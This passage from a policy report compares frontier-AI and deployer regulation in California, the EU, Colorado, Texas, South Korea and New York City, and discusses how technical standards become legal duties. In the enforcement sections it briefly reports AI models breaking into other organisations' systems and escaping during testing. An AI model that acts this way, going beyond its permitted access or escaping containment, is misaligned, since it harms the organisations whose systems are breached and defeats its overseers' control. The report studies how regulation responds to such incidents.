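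Companies that sign the Code also agree to define an acceptable level of risk in advance, and not to continue developing, selling or using a model that exceeds it. This commitment is the closest any of the four systems comes to SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. The company still sets that level, but the Commission can examine the model and disagree.

All developers of general-purpose models, apart from some that publish their models openly, must also give technical information to the companies that build on those models. A clinical-notes company could use this information to learn about a model's limitations and decide which checks to add. Under the American laws, it would get only what the developer publishes for everyone. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than any state law, and a wider set of harms that includes large-scale manipulation and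 violations of rights.

European law requires less public disclosure than California's, however. Developers send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and under the Code they publish summaries only where that helps to manage the risk. In California, journalists, competitors and watchdog groups can compare a company's conduct with its promises, as the Midas Project did, while in Europe officials have to do much of that work.

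### The record in California

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and much of the evidence it should produce is not yet public. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027. Until then, nobody outside government can say how many incidents developers have reported. New York's first figures are due from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

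The largest case so far concerns OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. The central allegation, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on it.

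Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance and of making deceptive claims about safety. Public nuisance is a long-standing legal idea that governments have used against conduct that endangers a whole community. Its use here supports the argument that existing law already reaches AI companies. But the state sued only after models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the case may take years to resolve. SB 53 was supposed to reveal weak precautions sooner, and it would have been more likely to do so if its definition of incidents had covered the break-ins.

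### The record in Brussels

The AI Office could only engage with developers informally until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained its powers to investigate and punish. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists these powers, which include demanding documents and obtaining access to a model for evaluation. The Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

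The AI Office soon used the mildest of those powers, the formal request for information. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Boursorama's *l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

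In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The following month Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Office can insist on answers, and it sent the requests because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

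*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. They disagree because the models escaped during testing, while the Act generally applies once a developer places a model on the market. The Commission's case is probably stronger for a model that the company already sells in Europe than for an internal research model. The American laws expressly cover internal use, but they mostly require the developer to describe how it manages the risk. If the Commission loses the argument, the AI Act, which grants the strongest powers, will have a gap at the testing stage, when these break-ins happened.

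Staffing may limit the Office as much as the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that size can examine a few models closely but could not repeat every test run by every developer that received a request. By early December neither the Commission nor California had announced a fine under its rules for frontier developers.

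### Voluntary testing in Washington

The US government has no comparable law and relies mainly on agreements. CSIS reports that Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 prompted the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

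These tests can find dangers a company has missed, and government experts may know more than a developer about weapons or foreign hackers. But a company that dislikes the results does not have to delay its release. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October developers had begun to adopt another self-regulatory safety framework, this one from President Trump.

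The federal government saw a threat to national security and issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls let officials quickly restrict who can use a model, but they do not require its developer to make it safer.

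## What existing laws require of deployers

The laws for frontier developers do not cover an employer, bank or benefits office that uses someone else's AI system to make decisions about people, but other laws do. Most of these other laws also bind the company that built the system. Much of this legislation does not apply yet. The EU has postponed its main duties until December 2027, and Colorado repealed its 2024 act before it took effect.

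### High-risk systems in the EU

Apart from outright bans, the AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as *high-risk*. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. This classification doesn't depend on training compute, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk while a very large chatbot is not.

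Suppose an employer buys software that ranks applicants by their CVs. The software company is the provider and must do most of the work before the sale. The current text of the AI Act, shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to identify the software's risks to people's health, safety and rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them through better design where technically feasible. The provider must examine the training data for bias and test the software against measures chosen in advance. It must also write instructions, make the software keep logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it. For most uses in Annex III, the provider then checks its own compliance.

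The employer's duties begin when it uses the software. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if it appears to pose a risk, stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities;
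- keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

This division largely matches what each company knows. The software company can test its product on thousands of CVs, while the employer can see whether its recruiters ever disagree with the ranking. But the employer has to monitor the software "on the basis of the instructions for use", so if those instructions leave out a weakness, the employer may follow them carefully and still miss it.

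An employer that wants to check whether its hiring software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group needs to know their ethnicity, which EU privacy law usually prevents it from recording. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, lets deployers process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. Previously the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The amendment does not require deployers to check for bias.

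Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe who the system could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. A bank therefore needs an assessment before it uses AI to score borrowers, but usually not before it uses AI to rank job applicants.

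### Who decides whether a system is high-risk

A provider can decide that a system listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act is not high-risk. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that sorts CVs by file type could qualify. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, which rules out software that evaluates the applicants themselves.

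A provider that considers its system exempt must write down why before the sale and enter the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened that entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the provider's reasons, so journalists and rejected applicants will find it harder to challenge a doubtful claim. The provider must still show the authorities its full assessment on request.

Under the articles reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could fall into the last group, and would then have to manage the quality of training data it has never seen.

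The 2026 amendment allows fines for an original provider that fails in its duty to help, unless its terms clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If they did, the employer may be unable to comply and may have to buy specialised software instead. That might be the safest result for applicants, but small employers may not realise that their use of a chatbot has made them providers.

### The new European timetable

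| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on some uses, such as most emotion recognition at work; a duty to train staff, which the 2026 amendment weakened |
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use permitted emotion recognition on them |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on using AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
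| 2 December 2027 | Provider and deployer duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Annex III duties were due to start in August 2026. The amendment attributes the delay to missing technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply, and to member states being slow to set up enforcement authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standards for high-risk systems in October 2026.

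Systems already on the market when the duties take effect will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements, and its customers are exempt from the deployer duties too. This gives companies a reason to release products early and avoid major improvements afterwards. Many AI products change so often that they will lose the exemption, but a simple scoring program could keep it for a long time.

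Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly give more time. She had already criticised the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline does not reduce those demands. The delay is evidence that the EU set duties before it had prepared the means to carry them out. It provides little evidence about whether deployers are the right target, since the providers' duties were also delayed.

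### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems, meaning those that helped to decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The law covered discrimination based on race, sex, age, disability and other protected characteristics, but excluded a company's own testing to find and prevent it (Colorado General Assembly, 2024).

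The act required developers to give deployers information about the system, including whatever they needed to assess its impact (Tech Policy Press, *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*). Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess each system every year and within 90 days of a modification, and tell people about its use (HR Dive). A developer that met the act's specific requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption (Plural Policy, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

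None of this ever took effect. The legislature moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's xAI then sued, alleging that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reported. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May.

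The lawsuit was one of several pressures. State officials, including Polis, had worried about innovation and competition ever since the first act passed. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. These concerns led to a bipartisan committee, whose recommendations the new law follows. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive". A broad duty on both developers and deployers therefore proved hard to sustain politically in Colorado, though nobody can say whether it would have reduced discrimination.

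### What replaced it

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the compulsory impact assessments. Most of the remaining requirements concern information and appeals.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a landlord that uses software to score applicants for a flat, for example, must display a notice that it does so. The software company must already have told the landlord what the software is for, what kinds of data trained it, its known limitations and how a person should review its results. If the landlord rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have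 the authority to change the decision, and must look at the relevant evidence rather than simply accept the score.

These rights help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, such as somebody else's eviction. They are less useful against bias, because a rejected applicant sees one decision and bias may show up only when someone compares thousands. The landlord and the software company could make that comparison, but the new law no longer requires either of them to.

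Ordinary discrimination law still applies, however. When a victim sues, the act requires the court to allocate fault between developer and deployer according to their share in the violation. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. This protects a small landlord from a software company whose terms would make its customers liable for everything. The developer is not liable if the deployer used the software for something it was never intended, marketed or configured to do.

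The act also excludes advertising, so an employer would not need to explain a social network's choice of who sees its job advertisement. This avoids the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan found in Texas's HB 1709. The act leaves out tools that only summarise or draft information for human review, and exempts most healthcare decisions by hospitals that are subject to federal privacy law, so it would do almost nothing about a wrong dose in an AI-written medical note. The EU's high-risk rules would cover the software that wrote the note only if it counted as a medical device that needed outside approval.

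Colorado expects enforcement to take little work. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

The attorney general also has to write detailed rules by 1 January. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules. The Chamber's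 complaint about timing is reasonable, since companies may see the final text only weeks before they have to follow it. A promise of lenient enforcement is a poor substitute for a later date, because careful companies will still spend the money to comply on time while careless ones wait.

### Texas and South Korea

Texas's HB 149, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Statistical evidence that a system disadvantages one group is not enough to prove intent, so if hiring software rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men, the state must still show that the developer or employer intended to discriminate. Private employers do not have to test their software or tell applicants about it, but government agencies and healthcare providers must make some disclosures.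 The attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct a violation.

An employer can easily tell what this law forbids, and complying costs little. But most biased software probably results from poor data or careless testing, which don't require bad intent. Because the law doesn't cover carelessness, it gives deployers little reason to look for bias.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model. It covers companies that develop AI or use it to offer products or services. They must tell users when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, a category that includes systems for healthcare, hiring and loans. For high-impact systems, they must also manage risks, provide for human oversight and, where technically possible, explain the results. An organisation that uses a finished product in its own work may count as a user, with none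 of these duties, so the act may not cover some of the employers and hospitals that the EU would call deployers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties in use | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | Oversight, monitoring, logs, informing people | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
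| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Notices, explanations, human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Texas HB 149 | Developers and deployers | No intentional discrimination or incitement | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers and companies offering AI products or services | Notices, risk management, human oversight | In force since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
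| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly bias audit, published results, notices | Enforced since July 2023 |

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record, and it puts duties only on deployers, not on the companies that make the tools. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose between candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

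The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an *impact ratio*. If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. The published figure might, however, help someone sue under discrimination law.

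In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires, searching as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (under 4 per cent).

Nobody knows how many of the 391 had to publish an audit, so these figures are not compliance rates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, which under the city's rules means that the tool's score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules the other factors. An employer that gives the score 30 per cent of the weight and an interview and work experience 35 per cent each is outside the law. It doesn't have to disclose this decision, and applicants can't see the weights.

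The share of employers that published a required audit could be about 5 per cent, if all 391 used covered tools, or 90 per cent, if only 20 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law did not cover its tool. Employers have a reason to decide that the law does not cover their tools, since a published audit may reveal bias.

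The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that some employers broke the law. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The city's 311 helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. The Department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

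### Did the law fail because it regulated deployers?

Regulating deployers made the law harder to enforce because New York has far more employers than companies selling hiring software. Many employers also depend on those companies for the data an auditor needs. If the law had put the duty on the software companies, one audit could have covered hundreds of customers, and an official could have checked each product on the market.

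But such an audit would not have been enough, because the same software may be fair at one company and biased at another. Companies attract different applicants and set different pass marks, and only the employer knows how much the score counts in the final decision.

A law regulating software companies would also have failed if each company could decide privately that it wasn't covered. The EU gives providers a similar choice, but makes them record their reasoning and register the system. New York could have used the same method by making every large employer file a statement of whether it uses hiring software and, if so, why the law does or does not apply. Most could have answered in a few lines. Officials would then have known which employers to check, and Wright and colleagues could have calculated a compliance rate.

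The low fines explain less than they seem to. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, but each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a full year could cost more than $500,000. Employers had little reason to fear that total because the city waited for complaints from applicants, who usually couldn't know that software had rejected them.

The evidence therefore suggests that the main problems were that employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them and that the city enforced it passively. The number of employers made both problems worse, but the city could have reduced them without moving the duty to software companies. No study has tested this directly, because no comparable city has tried the same law with compulsory statements or active inspections.

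Colorado's new law could repeat part of the problem. It covers software that "materially influences" a decision, and a deployer will usually be the first to judge whether its own software does. The attorney general's draft rules include a presumption of material influence, which would make it harder for a deployer to claim that a score hardly affected a decision. The Chamber of Commerce wants him to narrow that presumption. From January 2028 he must report, separately for developers and deployers, how many cases he has brought and how many companies he has given time to correct violations, but he need not count the companies that decided the law didn't apply to them.

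## Turning technical standards into legal duties

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because the *technical standards* for meeting them were not ready. Technical standards are published specifications of how to make, test or manage something. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks and test their software, but leaves much of the detail to these standards. Companies usually follow standards by choice, because their customers ask for it or because it saves them from inventing their own method. A law can make a standard compulsory or reward companies that follow it.

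### Principles, rules and who fills in the detail

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways of writing a legal requirement. A principle might require frontier AI systems to be "safe and secure", while a specific rule might set the protocol developers must use to test for dangerous abilities, or require them to train models with a particular technique.

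Under a specific rule, a company knows what to do and an official can easily check compliance. But the rule can quickly become outdated, and it encourages companies to meet its terms without asking whether they have made anything safer. A principle lasts longer and suits a regulator that doesn't yet know which precautions work best, but it leaves companies unsure what the law requires and costs more to enforce.

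Schuett and colleagues treat broad principles and specific rules as the ends of a scale. They ask separately how specific a requirement should be and who should specify it. Standards let a legislature answer these questions differently for different parts of the same duty. For example, it could require software that writes clinical notes from recordings to be accurate enough for medical use, and let specialists decide how many recordings a company must test it on, with which accents and how much background noise. The specialists could then revise the test without a new legislative vote.

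For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building government expertise. The law would probably become more specific over time. This advice rests on seven assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives conflict with the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's precautions than at writing detailed rules.

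They also assume that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. That is reasonable for a company with a large legal department, but it would not be for a small hospital that deploys AI. A law that binds both should therefore probably give deployers specific instructions sooner than developers.

### Five routes from a standard to a duty

| Route | Who writes the standard | Who approves it | What ignoring it means |
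|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a standard into law | Usually a private standards body | The legislature or an agency | The company breaks the law |
| EU presumption of conformity | European standards bodies | European Commission | No breach, but the company must show compliance another way |
| Safe harbour | An agency or standards body | The legislature, by naming the standard | No breach, but the company loses a defence |
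| Self-certification, as in S. 3312 | US Department of Commerce | The same department | The company risks a penalty |
| Industry body under government oversight | The industry body | A government commission | The company breaks a binding rule and risks a fine |

Writing a standard into law is the simplest route. American states do this with the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises every three years. Once a state adopts an edition, an electrician who ignores it breaks state law.

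However, the adopted edition goes out of date. If the law instead refers to whatever edition is newest, a private committee can change people's legal duties without any elected official's approval, which may be unconstitutional in some American states. This problem would be worse for AI than for wiring, because AI changes faster. A legislature would also need a standard precise enough for a court to tell whether a company had followed it, and few AI standards are that precise.

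### The European route

EU product laws have divided the work between legislators and standards bodies since 1985. The law sets the essential requirements, and *harmonised standards* supply the technical detail. As the European Commission described the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it works as follows for the AI Act:

1. The Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that cover particular articles of the Act.
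2. Their joint committee on AI writes the drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings and give advice but have no vote.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and its original request.
4. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

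The citation creates a *presumption of conformity*. If a company that sells hiring software follows a cited standard, the authorities have to treat the software as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that uses its own method has to show that the method satisfies the Act.

The process has been slow. The Commission made its first request in May 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the first standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. The standard took 41 months and covers quality management, one of the ten areas in which the Commission wants standards. The others include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

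A standard for hiring software may still be useful after such a delay, but one for testing models' hacking abilities might not be, since open-weight models have recently matched the best private ones in less than nine months.

The delay also costs companies money. In the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Union acknowledged that late standards had helped make compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies will probably have to wait longer. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish *prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard on the logs that AI systems must keep, on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties for hiring software and other listed uses begin. If the Commission again needs three months to cite it, companies will have about three months to adapt.

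CEN and CENELEC have tried to develop standards faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a procedure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it wins enough support during public consultation. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, so a flaw spotted during the consultation could remain in the standard that companies rely on. The two bodies call this an exceptional and temporary measure.

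### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' employers, the clients of any consultants among them, and the minutes of meetings.

The following month the Commission told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It later told the Ombudsman that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements and the standards bodies followed the proper procedure. The European Commission (2025) defended the process in a letter listing participants from outside industry, including organisations for consumers, trade unions, children's rights and equality. It argued that such groups take part much more in this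 process than in setting standards for other product safety laws.

In her decision of 25 November, given in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

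Her decision is a fair answer to the charge that the Commission neglected its job. It doesn't show that the committee is balanced, and outsiders can't easily find out while the experts' employers aren't published. Industry experts have to take part because they know how the systems work, but that is no reason to conceal who they work for. The Commission could make publishing affiliations a condition of its next request.

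### A safe harbour for good management

The best-known American candidate for a legal standard is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to organisations that build AI as well as those that use it. It groups their work under four headings:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for risks and how the organisation makes decisions about them.
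- **Map:** work out where people will use the system, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and prepare for failures.

The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It advises organisations to safely stop developing or using a system that poses an unacceptable risk, such as a catastrophic one, but each organisation decides which risks are unacceptable.

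A legislature can use such a framework to create a safe harbour. It imposes a duty, such as preventing discrimination, and gives companies that followed the framework a defence if the state sues them. Colorado's repealed act included such a defence, and Texas's HB 149 offers one to companies that find their own violations through internal review and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework.

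A safe harbour encourages careful management without making small companies follow a long document. But NIST wrote the framework as advice, and each organisation can choose the parts that suit it, so a court may struggle to decide whether a company has followed it. A notes company could appoint a risk manager, hold meetings, test its product and record that it tolerates one wrong dose per 500 drafts. It could then argue that it had followed all of the framework's recommendations.

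The legislature can reduce this problem by protecting companies only from penalties, so that injured patients can still sue, and by withdrawing the protection from a company that knew its precautions were failing. It should also be careful about automatically adopting future versions of the framework, because doing so lets federal officials change the defence that companies can use under state law. In July 2025, for example, the White House's *AI Action Plan* recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

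### Certifying oneself

In November 2023 Senator John Thune, a Republican, introduced S. 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was among its sponsors. According to Akin Gump's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation and Accountability Act* (2023), the bill distinguished developers from deployers, and "high-impact" systems from "critical-impact" ones, which included systems that manage critical infrastructure.

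As introduced, the bill would have worked like this for a critical-impact system:

1. The Department of Commerce, with advice from a committee, issues standards for testing the system.
2. The organisation that deploys the system assesses its risks.
3. That organisation certifies to the department that the system meets the standards.
4. If it doesn't comply, the department can seek a penalty.

In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress but also found serious shortcomings. A Senate committee replaced the original text with a substitute. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*, the bill reached the Senate calendar on 18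 December 2024, but it went no further before that Congress ended.

Self-certification is cheap for the government, and a signed statement has some force because a false claim may be easier to prove than poor engineering. But self-certification works only if somebody checks the statements. New York City's hiring law produced few published audits while officials waited for complaints.

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, notes that the EU also relies on a manufacturer's own declaration, while a draft federal bill released in June 2026 would require large frontier developers to use outside verifiers licensed by the government. The EU declaration is stronger than a signature alone because the provider must keep technical evidence and show it to the authorities on request.

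### The electricity model

The fifth route lets an industry write binding rules for itself. In August 2003 a blackout cut off power across much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which led to the following arrangement:

1. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which began as a voluntary industry association, writes a standard for the companies that run the power grid.
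2. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standard or sends it back. It can also order NERC to write one on a particular problem.
3. An approved standard binds the companies.
4. NERC enforces it and can fine a company that breaks it, under FERC's supervision.

In 2024 Christopher Covino proposed the same model for AI in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He objected that the US Senate's plans at the time concentrated on deployers such as banks and hospitals. As a warning, he cited the airline Delta, which faced investigations and lawsuits after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike forced it to cancel flights, while CrowdStrike seemed likely to escape legal liability. He thought Republicans would block a new agency with power to write AI standards, but might accept an industry body under government oversight. The Frontier Model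 Forum, an association of leading developers, could become that body.

Covino expects critics to worry about lax standards and companies policing themselves. He therefore wants a technically competent agency to supervise the industry body, and civil society to have a role. He also concedes that the electricity model took decades to develop, and that AI companies have far more influence over legislators than small water utilities, for which Congress was considering a similar scheme.

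Two further differences make the electricity model harder to apply to AI. Companies on a shared grid have a strong reason to discipline one another, because one company's failure can cut off its neighbours' power. AI developers compete, and one may gain customers when a rival's model fails, although a disaster could bring stricter rules for all of them. Inspectors can also measure physical quantities on a grid. The 2003 blackout began partly because power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, and a NERC standard now sets minimum distances between trees and major lines. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for a model's tendency to deceive people.

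FERC can reject a weak standard, but it can't write the replacement itself. An AI commission with the same powers would save the government some drafting, but it would still need to hire enough experts to recognise weaknesses in a standard written by the companies that know the most about AI.

### Managing a process or reaching a result

Most AI standards are *process standards*, which specify how a company should organise its work. A process standard for AI-drafted medical notes might require a written testing procedure, a responsible manager and a record of every complaint. A *result standard* specifies what the product has to achieve, such as no more than one wrong dose in 10,000 drafts. A company can follow the process standard and still sell an inaccurate product, or it might meet the result standard despite being badly organised.

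| Standard | What it asks for | Pass mark for the AI system | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks | None | Voluntary since 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for an organisation that builds or uses AI | None | Published in 2023; auditors can certify organisations |
| EN 18286 | A quality management system for providers of AI systems | None | Cited in the EU since October 2026 |
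| prEN 18228 | Risk management by providers | None: the provider sets its own criteria | Draft, in consultation since May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Criteria for judging whether a protective measure works | Draft, in consultation since May 2026 |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an AI management standard from the two main international standards bodies. An organisation that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, audits itself and corrects problems. It also works through a list of possible safeguards and must justify any that it leaves out. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation has a working method for managing AI, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular product is safe.

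The European Commission decided that this standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new one, which became EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the new standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. The standard mainly helps providers comply with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. Providers will still have to show separately that their systems are accurate and secure.

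A pass mark would matter most in risk management. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It requires a provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, identify hazards, test the system, reduce the risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The committee has left each provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. Critics complain that standards committees settle moral and political questions in private, but they are only partly right here, because providers will settle this one even more privately. Whether hiring software may reject slightly more qualified women than men is a moral and political question, and so is how many wrong doses patients should accept. The draft includes guidance on setting criteria for interference with fundamental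 rights, but a company could follow it and still choose a level of interference that most people would reject.

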